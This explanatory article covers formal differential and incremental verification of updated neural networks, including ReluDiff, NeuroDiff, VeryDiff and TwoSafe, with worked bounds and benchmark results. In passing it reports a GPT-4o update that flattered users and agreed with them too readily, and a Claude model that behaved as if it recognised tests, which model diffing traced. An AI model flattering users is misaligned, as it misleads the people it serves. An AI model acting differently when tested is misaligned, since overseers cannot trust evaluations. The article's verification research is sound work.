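# Differential and incremental verification of neural network updates

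## What does it mean to check an update instead of the whole model?

Differential verification and incremental verification are methods for checking a neural network after its developers have changed it. Both use a reference model, which is an earlier version that has already been examined, and an updated model, which the developers made from the reference model or intend to replace it with. In differential verification, a program proves how far the outputs of the two models can differ on the same input. In incremental verification, a program proves a property of the updated model and saves time by reusing parts of the proof for the reference model. Less formally, testers run both versions on the same questions, and researchers compare what happens inside them. The alternative is to examine every new version from scratch.

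### Networks and their weights

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. The inputs might be the pixels of a photograph or numerical codes for a piece of text. The computation runs through a sequence of layers, and Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the i-th layer as

zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here zᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers from the previous layer, Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, bᵢ is a list of constants called biases, and σ is an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The smallest example in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) is f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which has one weight (2) and one bias (1), whereas large language models have billions of weights.

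Training adjusts a network's weights and biases (from here on, "weights" means both) until the outputs fit the data. The architecture, meaning the number and size of the layers and the connections between them, normally stays fixed. For a given architecture, the weights determine the output for every input. Many networks are classifiers, which output one number per class, and the class with the largest number is the answer. A language model is a classifier of this sort at each step, with the possible next words or word fragments as its classes.

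### What developers change, and how much of it

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller body of data chosen for some purpose, such as following instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it learns to give answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 per cent unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly all the weight matrices at similar rates, so an examiner could not find them all by concentrating on a few layers. Only the normalisation layers, which rescale numbers between the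 other layers, hardly changed.

These shares depend on the number format. Most language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with coarse steps, and Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they lay within 0.00001 of each other. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a single step of reinforcement learning computes a change for about 99 per cent of the weights, but a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size is lost in rounding to bfloat16. The training software keeps a more precise copy in which these small changes add up, and some later cross a rounding boundary. The measurements in *Sparsity Curse* (2026) are consistent with this, since the share of changed weights grows as training goes on. Rounding is probably not the only cause, as *The Path Not Taken* (2025)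 treats it as amplifying a bias that reinforcement learning already has in which weights it moves. Most weights may therefore be unchanged between one pair of files but not after a longer run of the same training.

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, the developer trains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1 per cent. The adapter file is small, but the product generally changes every entry of the full matrix. In this example, LoRA limits the rank of the change (the number of independent directions in it) to 16 out of a possible 4,096. The reinforcement-learning updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured changed few entries but had over 99 per cent of the possible rank. An update can therefore be small by one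 measure and large by another, and different checking methods exploit different kinds of smallness.

Pruning and quantisation reduce the memory or compute a model needs to run. Pruning sets a chosen share of the weights to zero and may leave the rest unchanged. Quantisation rounds the weights to a coarser grid, for instance from 16 bits to 8 or 4. This changes nearly all the weights, but plain rounding changes none of them by more than half a grid step.

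Retraining from scratch changes practically every weight. Comparing the old and new networks weight by weight is then no longer meaningful, because two networks can compute exactly the same function with their internal units in a different order. A new product generation often has a new architecture too, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) points out for language models. In that case, it may be impossible to compute a weight difference.

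### Properties of one model, relations between two

Most work on formal verification concerns a single network. In the general form given by Liu and colleagues, the property to verify is that if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. A standard example is a network that steers an aircraft away from others and always takes the action with the lowest score. Albarghouthi describes one desired property of this network, which is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500 whenever its own aircraft is fast and the intruder is slow and more than 55,947 feet away. Another common property is robustness. For example, every image within a small distance of a given photograph of a dog should still be classified as "dog".

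A relation between two networks has a different form, because both f and g appear in it. Albarghouthi imagines a developer who wants to replace an image classifier f with a smaller and faster g, and who would like to prove that the two choose the same class for every input. As it stands that demand is hopeless, since most combinations of pixels are noise on which nobody cares what the networks answer. The usual remedy is to restrict the inputs to a region, such as slight variations of some real images. Two relations of this kind recur throughout the field:

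- **Top-1 equivalence**: for every input in the region, the two networks choose the same class.
- **Epsilon-equivalence**: for every input in the region, the two outputs differ by less than a chosen number epsilon.

Neither kind of statement replaces the other. Take f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) again, with inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose an update turns the weight 2 into 2.1. The outputs of the two versions never differ by more than 0.1. But f never exceeds 3 on this region, and the updated network reaches 3.1, so a property that held of the reference model has failed under a very small change. Conversely, a network that always puts out zero satisfies "never above 3" and is as much as 3 away from f. (Knowing both the old bound and the size of the change does allow one to conclude "never above 3.1"; when such inferences are good enough is a separate matter.)

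Two-model relations are attractive because they need no definition of correct behaviour. Nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat or translate a sentence well, and Albarghouthi, among others, holds that stating the right property is harder than proving it. A relation uses the reference model in place of the missing definition, so a perfectly equivalent update will have any fault the reference model has.

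### Sound and complete verification

Testing checks a finite number of inputs out of a practically infinite set. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a property holds for every input in a stated region. A verifier, the program that searches for such proofs, can report that the property holds, that it fails (ideally with a counterexample, a specific input that breaks it), or that the result is unknown.

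A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always proves or disproves the property given enough time. Many verifiers are sound but incomplete because they save computation by covering infinitely many inputs with ranges that may be wider than the true ranges. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs zero. For x between 0 and 1, each term ranges from 0 to 1. A verifier that keeps only these ranges does not track that the two terms are always equal, so it bounds the output between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.5.

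Complete verifiers remove the slack by splitting the problem into cases. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, which a solver can analyze exactly. But n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023, *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*), so much of the work in designing practical tools goes into choosing which few ReLUs to split.

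The condition "given enough time" therefore matters a good deal. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarises the yearly competition for such tools, in which every problem has a time limit and a tool that runs out of time scores nothing. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so the organisers evidently regard a wrong verdict as far worse than none.

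### Regression tests and code diffs

The idea of checking the change comes from software engineering. A regression test checks that something that worked before an update still works after it, and engineers collect these tests and rerun them at every change. Code review uses a diff, a list of the lines that differ between two versions, so a colleague can read forty changed lines instead of the whole program.

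Regression testing carries over to neural networks better than reading diffs does. A regression test needs only inputs and outputs, which a network has, but reading a diff depends on the change being local and legible. Ugare and colleagues point out that a change to a program often affects only a small part of it, while most updates to a network perturb weights across one or many layers. At the rates Mukherjee and colleagues found, supervised fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights alters at least 6.8 billion of them. In one of their sparser cases, reinforcement learning left 95.2 per cent of a 70-billion-weight model unchanged but still altered more than 3 billion weights. No single weight has a meaning that a reviewer could approve or reject. The reviewer also can't ignore the unchanged parts of the network, because a changed weight in an early layer alters what all the later layers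 receive.

Chris Olah, who researches interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), and colleagues brought the diff into AI safety. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the proposal to 2018 and to Olah's group at the time, the Clarity team at OpenAI. An early public description, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), is of a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts, which might let an overseer follow how a model changes during training. The 2024 note, which Olah co-wrote after moving to Anthropic, spelled out the analogy with the words "Just as we review software in terms of incremental diffs". It suggested that one might review a model's safety by looking at how it has changed since the last version the developer deployed. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*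 (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) followed with a method for tracking internal features through fine-tuning. By 2025, according to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic was using model diffing in the safety documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to trace when in training the model began to behave as if it recognised tests. Broadly, model diffing means any study of what differs between two models. In a narrower sense, which LessWrong's *Model Diffing* page also records, it means the study of internal changes due to fine-tuning.

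Even when an update changes nearly all of a model's weights, it may be easier to check than the whole model. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) argues that the effects of fine-tuning should be easier to understand than the model as a whole, because fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training and has narrower aims. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuned models largely keep the internal structure of the model they came from. This reasoning assumes that a change to most of the weights can still be small in some better description, which counting the changed weights can neither confirm nor rule out.

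### What survives when the weights change?

What an examiner learns about a model, by proof or by experiment, applies to one set of weights, and after an update the examiner needs to know how much of it still holds. For formal proofs, the default used to be to assume that nothing did. Ugare and colleagues observe that existing complete verifiers had to start again after even a slight modification, so developers kept relying on test-set accuracy.

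Rerunning the old tests on an updated language model does not guarantee a comparable result, because the update can push the model outside the range where the tests work. Fine-tuning for a user's task or preferred style can compromise a model's safety, and it is hard to tell by how much. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that the safety result can change with the choice of benchmark and automated judge. Some fine-tuned models gave incoherent replies to the safety questions, and the automated judges were unreliable on those replies.

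An update can also change a model in ways that no existing test covers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest, as a hypothetical, that comparing the internals of the old and new versions could have flagged the problem before release. The case shows why a developer might want a method that looks for differences without knowing in advance which ones.

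Researchers have developed four kinds of answer:

- **Proof**: a verifier bounds how far the two models' outputs can differ, or shows that they choose the same class, for every input in a region.
- **Proof reuse**: a verifier proves the old property again for the updated model, guided by the record of how the earlier proof went.
- **Sampled comparison**: testers run both models on the same finite set of inputs and estimate from the results how often, and in what way, their behaviour differs.
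- **Inspection of internals**: researchers compare the weights of the two models, or the activations (the numbers that the layers pass along while a model runs), and try to work out what the update has added or removed.

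## How can a proof bound the difference between two networks?

Differential verification bounds the difference between two networks by tracking it layer by layer. Computing each network's output range separately and subtracting one from the other also gives a sound bound, but it is usually far too wide to prove epsilon-equivalence. As early as 2020, differential verification produced proofs that leading general-purpose tools of the time could not find.

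### Why subtracting two separate analyses fails

Interval analysis replaces every number in a computation with a range that must contain it. If a lies between 1 and 2 and b lies between 3 and 5, then a + b lies between 4 and 7. Multiplying a range by a constant multiplies both ends, and swaps them if the constant is negative. In a subtraction, the smallest result comes from the smallest a and the largest b, so a − b lies between 1 − 5 = −4 and 2 − 3 = −1. A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. To analyse a network, the verifier gives each input a range and applies these rules layer by layer until it has a range for each output.

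*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) shows why subtracting two networks' output ranges gives a loose bound on their difference, using networks that each consist of a single multiplication. One computes 2.1x and the other 2x, for x between −1 and 1. Their output ranges are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], and subtracting these gives [−4.1, 4.1]. The true difference is 0.1x, which stays within [−0.1, 0.1], so the computed bound is 41 times as wide as it needs to be. The difference could reach 4.1 only if the first network received x = 1 while the second received x = −1, but subtracting the ranges ignores the fact that both receive the same x.

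A verifier can keep such a record by storing formulas in x, called symbolic intervals, instead of plain ranges. It then subtracts 2x from 2.1x to get 0.1x, and computes bounds on 0.1x only at the end. Symbolic intervals are exact as long as every operation is linear, but a ReLU is not. On the range from −1 to 1, max(0, 2.1x) is flat below zero and sloped above it, so no single linear formula describes it. A simple symbolic verifier then falls back on plain ranges. It records [0, 2.1] for one network and [0, 2] for the other, which gives a difference of [−2, 2.1], although the true difference lies in [0, 0.1].

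Merging both networks into one large network that takes a single input and outputs the difference did not solve this problem for two leading general-purpose verifiers of the time, ReluVal and DeepPoly. Paulsen and colleagues tested them on what should be the easiest case, two identical copies of one network. ReluVal ran for several hours without finishing. DeepPoly is not a complete verifier and could not have proved the copies equal however long it ran. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second, for any epsilon.

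### The difference, one layer at a time

ReluDiff requires two networks with the same architecture, so that every neuron in the reference model has a counterpart in the updated model. For each pair, the verifier computes ranges for the reference neuron's value, the updated neuron's value and the difference between them. All differences are zero at the input because both networks receive the same x.

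Suppose that a reference neuron has the value n and passes it on through a connection with weight w, while in the updated model these are n′ and w′. The difference that arrives at the other end is w′n′ − wn. Adding and subtracting w′n turns this into

w′n′ − wn = w′(n′ − n) + (w′ − w)n

The term w′(n′ − n) is the difference from the previous layer multiplied by the updated network's weight. The term (w′ − w)n is the difference this layer introduces, equal to the weight difference times the reference neuron's value. The verifier adds these terms over all incoming connections, plus any difference between the biases. It never subtracts one network's full range from the other's. When the weights are identical and the previous layer's difference is zero, both terms are zero, which is why the case of two identical copies is trivial for ReluDiff.

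Bounding the difference after a ReLU takes more care. Over a given region of inputs, a ReLU may be active (it always passes its input on), inactive (it always outputs zero) or unstable (it is active for some inputs and inactive for others). Each neuron in a pair can be in any of these states, so there are nine combinations. If both neurons are active, the difference passes through unchanged, and if both are inactive, it becomes zero. If one is active and the other inactive, the difference is the active neuron's value, with a minus sign if that neuron belongs to the reference model.

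The remaining five combinations each contain at least one unstable neuron. If the reference neuron is always active and the updated neuron is unstable, the difference after the ReLU is d when the updated neuron is active and −n when it outputs 0, where d = n′ − n is the difference before the ReLU. In both cases the result equals max(−n, d), which the verifier can bound from the ranges it already has. When both neurons are unstable, the verifier uses the fact that a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart. For example, if n′ is larger than n by at most 0.1, the difference after the ReLU is between 0 and 0.1.

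This is enough to repair the example of 2.1x and 2x. Take 2x as the reference model and 2.1x as the updated model. Before the ReLU, the difference lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Both neurons are unstable, and after the ReLU the difference still lies in [−0.1, 0.1], where subtracting the separate ranges gave [−2, 2.1]. (Paulsen and colleagues' published algorithm has a looser upper limit for this case. They note that they proved the tight one only after submitting the paper.)

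Now add a second layer with a weight of 3 in the reference model and 3.1 in the updated one. The difference from the first layer contributes 3.1 × [−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.31, 0.31]. The reference neuron's value lies in [0, 2], so the difference in the new weights contributes 0.1 × [0, 2] = [0, 0.2]. Adding these gives [−0.31, 0.51]. The true difference runs from 0 to 0.51, so the upper limit is exact and the lower limit is somewhat loose. Analyzing the two networks separately would have given [−6, 6.51].

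Paulsen and colleagues also work through a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output, whose weights they round to whole numbers. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [4, 6] and [1, 5]. In one first-layer neuron, rounding changes the weights from 1.9 and −2.1 to 2 and −2, so the difference before the ReLU is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies in [0.5, 1.1]. Both versions of this neuron are unstable, so the ReLU widens the range to [0, 1.1]. The other neuron changes by −0.1x₁, which lies in [−0.6, −0.4], and the ReLU leaves this range unchanged because the neuron is active in both versions. At the output, ReluDiff bounds the difference to [−0.53, 6.81]. Subtracting the output bounds of two ordinary interval analyses gives [−25.76, 22.93], and even with symbolic intervals, subtracting at the end gives [−21.36, 19.13].

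### Splitting the inputs when the bound is too loose

If the output difference stays below epsilon, the proof is finished. Otherwise, ReluDiff checks a fixed number of sample inputs for violations of the property. If it finds none, it splits the input region in two and analyses each half separately. Smaller regions have fewer unstable ReLUs, so the analysis needs less approximation. Splitting the running example at x = 0 removes all the slack. Both neurons are inactive on the left half and active on the right half, where the difference after the second layer is exactly 3.1 × 0.1x + 0.1 × 2x = 0.51x.

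With many inputs, the verifier has to choose which one to split. ReluDiff scores each input by multiplying the largest possible difference between the two networks' gradients (rates of change) by the width of the input's range, then splits the input with the highest score. A single-network tool would choose the input that most affects the output, which can be the wrong choice for a comparison. In one of Paulsen and colleagues' examples, x₁ has the stronger effect on the reference model's output, but the two networks' gradients differ by only 0.1 for x₁ and may differ by as much as 1 for x₂. The scores are 0.15 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so ReluDiff splits x₂.

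With better bounds, a verifier needs to split the input region far fewer times. For one input region of ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft, ReluVal had to check over 66 million sub-regions, compared with about 66 thousand for ReluDiff. ReluDiff finished the 42 networks in this test in under 50 seconds, while ReluVal took more than six hours.

In all, Paulsen and colleagues posed 842 problems on 49 networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Besides ACAS Xu, the networks included classifiers for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and for human activities recorded by a smartphone. ReluDiff proved 745 of the properties, while ReluVal proved 413 and DeepPoly proved fewer than that.

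Paulsen and colleagues made each updated model in this test by cutting the weights from 32 bits to 16, which typically changes a weight by less than a tenth of a per cent. Even so, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 properties on the largest digit classifier, which has 4,096 hidden neurons, when every pixel could vary by 3 grey levels out of 255.

### NeuroDiff's tilted bounds

ReluDiff gives up its formulas whenever it meets an unstable neuron. After the ReLU in the running example, it records only that the difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever x is. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, replaced these flat limits with sloping ones that still depend on x. If the difference d before the ReLU ranges from l (below zero) to u (above zero), then in the general case the difference afterwards lies between

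(d − u) × (−l)/(u − l) and (d − l) × u/(u − l)

With d = 0.1x, l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, the limits are 0.05x − 0.05 and 0.05x + 0.05. At any given x the gap between them is 0.1, half of what it was. The extreme values over the whole region are still −0.1 and 0.1, so the benefit appears only later in the network, where the terms in x are still present and can cancel against others. Paulsen and Wang call these limits convex approximations. They are harder to derive than the limits for a single network because the result depends on both the neuron's value and the difference. The verifier must enclose a folded surface between two planes, whereas for a single network it only has to enclose a bent curve between two lines.

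For some unstable neurons, NeuroDiff also introduces a new variable, say x₃, to represent the difference at that neuron in later layers. If one path through the network adds this difference and another subtracts it, the two occurrences of x₃ partly cancel, whereas the widths of two plain ranges would add up. New variables make the matrices larger and slow the computation. A variable added in a later layer also removes references to earlier ones, because one new variable cannot refer to another in NeuroDiff. Paulsen and Wang therefore add variables for only a limited number of unstable neurons, starting with the earliest layers, where errors can grow through the most subsequent layers.

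The paper's small example has two inputs, each between −2 and 2. Analyzing the two networks separately and subtracting the results bounds the output difference by [−21.83, 21.12], while ReluDiff bounds it by [−3.11, 2.56]. Using sloping limits narrows the range to [−1.97, 1.42], and adding one new variable narrows it further to [−1.65, 1.18].

The two ideas also depend on each other on real networks. Paulsen and Wang measured the average bound after a single pass through the largest digit classifier, with every pixel free to vary by 8 grey levels. The average was 3.80 for the baseline, a version of ReluDiff upgraded with a better analysis of the individual networks. Adding only the new variables lowered it to 3.77, adding only the sloping limits lowered it to 2.39, and adding both lowered it to 1.30. When 24 pixels of an image could take any value, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 properties on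 this network and the upgraded ReluDiff proved one. These tests show that NeuroDiff can handle larger input regions, but not that it can handle larger updates, because they used the same 16-bit updates as before.

### Zonotopes

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, took up the method again with a different way of describing sets of values. Their tool, VeryDiff, uses zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and a number of variables e₁, e₂, … that can each take any value from −1 to 1. Every neuron's value is a formula of the form

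c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ

and the zonotope is the set of all points that these formulas reach as the variables vary. With two neurons, this might be a line segment, a parallelogram or a many-sided figure that is symmetric about its centre. The range of a single neuron is easy to read off. It runs from c minus the sum of the absolute values of the g's to c plus that sum.

Zonotopes suit neural networks because an affine layer, which multiplies by weights and adds biases, turns one zonotope into another exactly. The neurons also share variables, so the verifier tracks how their values vary together. Active and inactive ReLUs add no error. For an unstable ReLU, the verifier encloses the bent curve in a sloping band and adds a variable for the position within the band. In the running example, x is e₁ and the reference neuron's input is 2e₁. The ReLU's output is enclosed by 0.5 + e₁ + 0.5e₂,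 where e₂ represents the approximation error.

Subtracting the separate analyses gives a loose bound even when they share variables. In the example, the updated neuron becomes 0.525 + 1.05e₁ + 0.525e₃, where e₃ is its own error variable. Most of the e₁ terms cancel in the subtraction, but the verifier treats e₂ and e₃ as unrelated, so their contributions add up and the bound on the difference is [−1.05, 1.10]. This is about half the width of the plain interval result but still more than ten times too wide.

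### VeryDiff and the nine cases

VeryDiff therefore propagates three zonotopes, one for each network and a third, the differential zonotope, for their difference. Any pair of outputs that the two networks can produce must fit all three. At an affine layer, VeryDiff uses the rule from ReluDiff with the roles of the networks exchanged, so it multiplies the old difference by the reference model's weights and the weight difference by the updated model's values. Both versions of the rule are exact. At a ReLU, VeryDiff distinguishes the same nine combinations as before.

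| States of the two neurons | Combinations | Differential zonotope after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Both inactive | 1 | Zero |
| One active, one inactive | 2 | The active neuron's value, with the appropriate sign |
| Both active | 1 | The incoming difference, unchanged |
| One unstable, one inactive | 2 | The unstable neuron's approximated output, with the appropriate sign |
| One unstable, one active | 2 | The incoming difference, corrected for what the unstable ReLU cuts off, with a new error variable |
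| Both unstable | 1 | The incoming difference times a factor between 0 and 1, shifted if necessary, with a new error variable |

Only the last three combinations add an error beyond those already in the two separate analyses. When both neurons are unstable, VeryDiff sets the factor and the width of the band so that the band contains zero, the incoming difference, and everything in between. In the running example, the incoming difference is 0.1e₁ and the factor is 0.5, so the outgoing difference is 0.05e₁ + 0.05e₄, which lies within [−0.1, 0.1].

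This is the same sloping band that NeuroDiff finds. But VeryDiff routinely gives the error a variable, here e₄, so the error can cancel in later layers, whereas NeuroDiff has to limit how many variables it uses. If the bound at the output is still too loose, VeryDiff splits the input region, as its predecessors do. It is sound but not guaranteed to be complete. The two networks must have the same number of layers, but the verifier can pad a narrower layer with zeros, so it can compare a network with a version from which a developer has removed whole neurons.

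### How VeryDiff compares with other tools

Teuber and colleagues also tested epsilon-equivalence on larger updates than the 16-bit ones. For ACAS, they used networks from which earlier researchers had pruned 5 to 30 per cent of the neurons, with an epsilon of 0.05 on scores that run from about −0.5 to 0.5. For MNIST, they used a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, 5 per cent of them pruned, and an epsilon of 1. They compared their tool with two specialised equivalence verifiers, NNEquiv and MILPEquiv, and two general verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which analysed the merged pair. Every tool had two minutes per problem. The table shows how many of the 306 ACAS problems and 701 MNIST problems each tool settled.

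| Tool | ACAS: proved | ACAS: counterexample | MNIST: proved | MNIST: counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | not run in full | not run in full |

VeryDiff proved the most properties in both families, and twice as many as α,β-CROWN on MNIST. On ACAS problems that VeryDiff and the tool being compared both settled, VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster than α,β-CROWN and 141 times faster than Marabou. The comparison somewhat disadvantages α,β-CROWN, which can use a graphics processor but was limited here to a single processor thread.

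α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples on MNIST, while VeryDiff found 62. NNEquiv also found more than VeryDiff. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN did better because of its built-in adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that break the property. VeryDiff only tries the centre of each region and the points that look worst in its own approximation. Finding counterexamples matters as much to a developer as proofs do, because it shows which updates need attention. About half of the ACAS problems had a counterexample, so pruning had often moved an output by more than the permitted 0.05.

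NeuroDiff needed a separate comparison because its program checks only one chosen output of the network. On that easier property, VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS problems to NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 MNIST problems to NeuroDiff's 410. The MNIST margin is modest for four years of progress, although VeryDiff was also typically 4.5 times faster on the MNIST problems that both tools settled.

In the longer preprint of the same paper, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) tested how much of VeryDiff's success comes from tracking the difference rather than from good engineering. They ran the tool again without its differential zonotope, so that it simply subtracted the two separate analyses. This made little difference on ACAS, where the full tool proved 150 properties and the reduced one 149, and the full tool was usually slightly slower on problems that both could solve. On the pruned MNIST classifier,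 however, the full tool proved 352 properties and the reduced one 23.

The number of inputs probably explains the contrast. An ACAS network has five inputs, and a verifier can cut five ranges into small pieces until even crude bounds suffice. An image has 784, far too many to cut up in this way, so the bounds have to be good to begin with. (For Top-1 equivalence, tracking the difference gave no advantage even on images.)

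Every tool in the table had to prove the same relation between two networks, so the speed-ups show that bounding the difference is faster when the tool computes it directly. They don't measure the time saved by checking an update instead of the whole model. VeryDiff analyses both networks in full and then the difference as well, so a single pass takes more computation than a single pass over the updated model alone.

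### Larger updates and deeper networks

These methods rely on the two networks being close. Each affine layer adds new error in proportion to the weight difference, and when that difference is large, the differential zonotope is hardly tighter than plain subtraction. Teuber and colleagues tested how the weight difference affects proof speed on small networks that classify rice grains, using a form of equivalence that covers only the reference model's confident answers. They pruned between 10 and 90 per cent of the neurons and retrained some of the pruned networks. Where the weight differences added up to less than 20, tracking the difference typically made the proof more than 100 times faster. The speedup shrank as the total difference grew, and the best gains came when that total was below about 100.

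Retraining adds to the weight difference even if it restores the accuracy. In another test, Teuber and colleagues pruned 21 or 51 per cent of the weights of several digit classifiers and trained them further, until they were about as accurate as before. Of 3,200 epsilon-equivalence problems on these networks, VeryDiff proved 484 and found counterexamples for 310. Roughly three quarters remained undecided after two minutes. Without the differential zonotope, VeryDiff proved only 106.

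Depth also reduces the advantage, which was smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two. One reason is that more layers bring more changed weights. Teuber and colleagues conjecture that there is also a wrapping effect, in which each layer's bounds include the slack from the previous layer and add more. They advise developers who intend to verify equivalence to make networks wider rather than deeper. Few developers of large models are likely to follow this advice, and recurrent networks and transformers need further rules in any case.

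Another limit is that the proofs treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while a computer rounds at every step. ReluDiff rounds its bounds outwards to be safe, but Teuber and colleagues object that this ignores the rounding errors the network makes when it runs. They say that no available equivalence verifier, including their own, has a principled answer to this problem, so they left the 16-bit networks out of their tests. The update to those networks consists entirely of rounding, so the earlier proofs from 2020 are weakest on the kind of change they addressed.

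### One network, two inputs

The method needs two computations that stay close together, so it also applies to a single network run on two similar inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues used this in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (June 2026) to verify global robustness, which concerns every pair of similar inputs in a region, whereas ordinary robustness concerns only the inputs near one given input.

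No useful classifier could satisfy this requirement literally, because inputs on opposite sides of the boundary between two classes can be arbitrarily close together. Athavale and colleagues therefore consider only confident answers. Their stricter version requires that if the network is confident about one input, every input within a small tolerance of it receives the same class. The milder version applies only if the network is confident about both inputs. Suppose a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95 per cent confidence and, after a few pixels are changed, as a cat with 60 per cent confidence. With a confidence threshold of 80 per cent, this violates the stricter version. The milder version allows it, on the reasoning that a careful user would reject the 60 per cent answer anyway.

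The weight difference is now zero, so no layer introduces any new difference. Instead, the difference is there from the start, and the difficulty lies in describing it. Let two inputs x and y lie between 0 and 1, and at most 0.1 apart. If the verifier describes both by the same formula, 0.5 + 0.5e₁, it only covers pairs in which they are equal, and the proof is unsound. If it gives each a variable of its own, it allows them to be as much as 1 apart. And if it describes y as x plus a small extra term, y can stray outside the region, as far as −0.1 or 1.1. Athavale and colleagues' solution is to let the two inputs share most of their movement and to give each a small remainder:

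x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂

y = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃

The difference is 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃, which never exceeds 0.1 in size. Athavale and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that these formulas cover exactly the permitted pairs. They call the construction a differential halo zonotope, after the small zone around each shared point. Splitting must also change, because cutting the input region in half would lose pairs with one member on each side of the cut. Their tool, TwoSafe, instead splits the ranges of the variables e₁, e₂ and e₃, which leaves a little overlap between the parts.

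The earlier verifier for this property handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe proved the strict version for an activity classifier with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs in 1.4 seconds, at a tolerance of 0.001 and a confidence threshold of 60 per cent, where the earlier tool ran out of memory. That tolerance is tiny, because the inputs range from −1 to 1. TwoSafe's developers had also trained the classifier with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier. At a tolerance of 0.01, TwoSafe could prove the strict version only for answers with more than 99 per cent confidence. Deeper networks took longer to verify here as well. For an ACAS network with 300 ReLUs in six layers, the strict proof took three minutes at a threshold of 99 per cent and almost two hours at 70 per cent, and at 60 per cent it did not finish within the two-hour limit.

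## What counts as the same behaviour, and how hard is it to prove?

The proofs described so far mostly establish epsilon-equivalence, which limits how much an update can change a network's outputs. This is often the wrong guarantee for a classifier, because a very small change in the outputs can change which class scores highest. Proving that the class stays the same is, in theory, about as hard as proving epsilon-equivalence. In practice, though, tracking the difference between the two networks does not help prove that the class stays the same, unless the proof covers only inputs on which the reference model is confident.

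### Three definitions

Let f be the reference model, g the updated model and X a region of inputs.

- **Epsilon-equivalence**: ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in X. The bars measure the size of a list of numbers, here by its largest absolute value, so no single output may move by ε or more.
- **Top-1 equivalence**: argmax f(x) = argmax g(x) for every x in X, where argmax is the position of the largest output.
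- **Confidence-based equivalence**, or delta-Top-1 equivalence: argmax f(x) = argmax g(x) for every x in X on which f's confidence in its answer is at least δ.

Confidence here means the value that the softmax function assigns to the chosen class. Softmax turns raw scores z₁, …, zₙ, called logits, into positive numbers that add up to 1 by dividing each exp(zᵢ) by the sum of all the exponentials.

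Epsilon-equivalence suits networks that output a quantity, and Top-1 equivalence suits classifiers. *CEG4N* (2022), for example, uses Top-1 equivalence to compare a network with its quantised version. Teuber and colleagues proposed the confidence-based relation in the paper that introduced VeryDiff.

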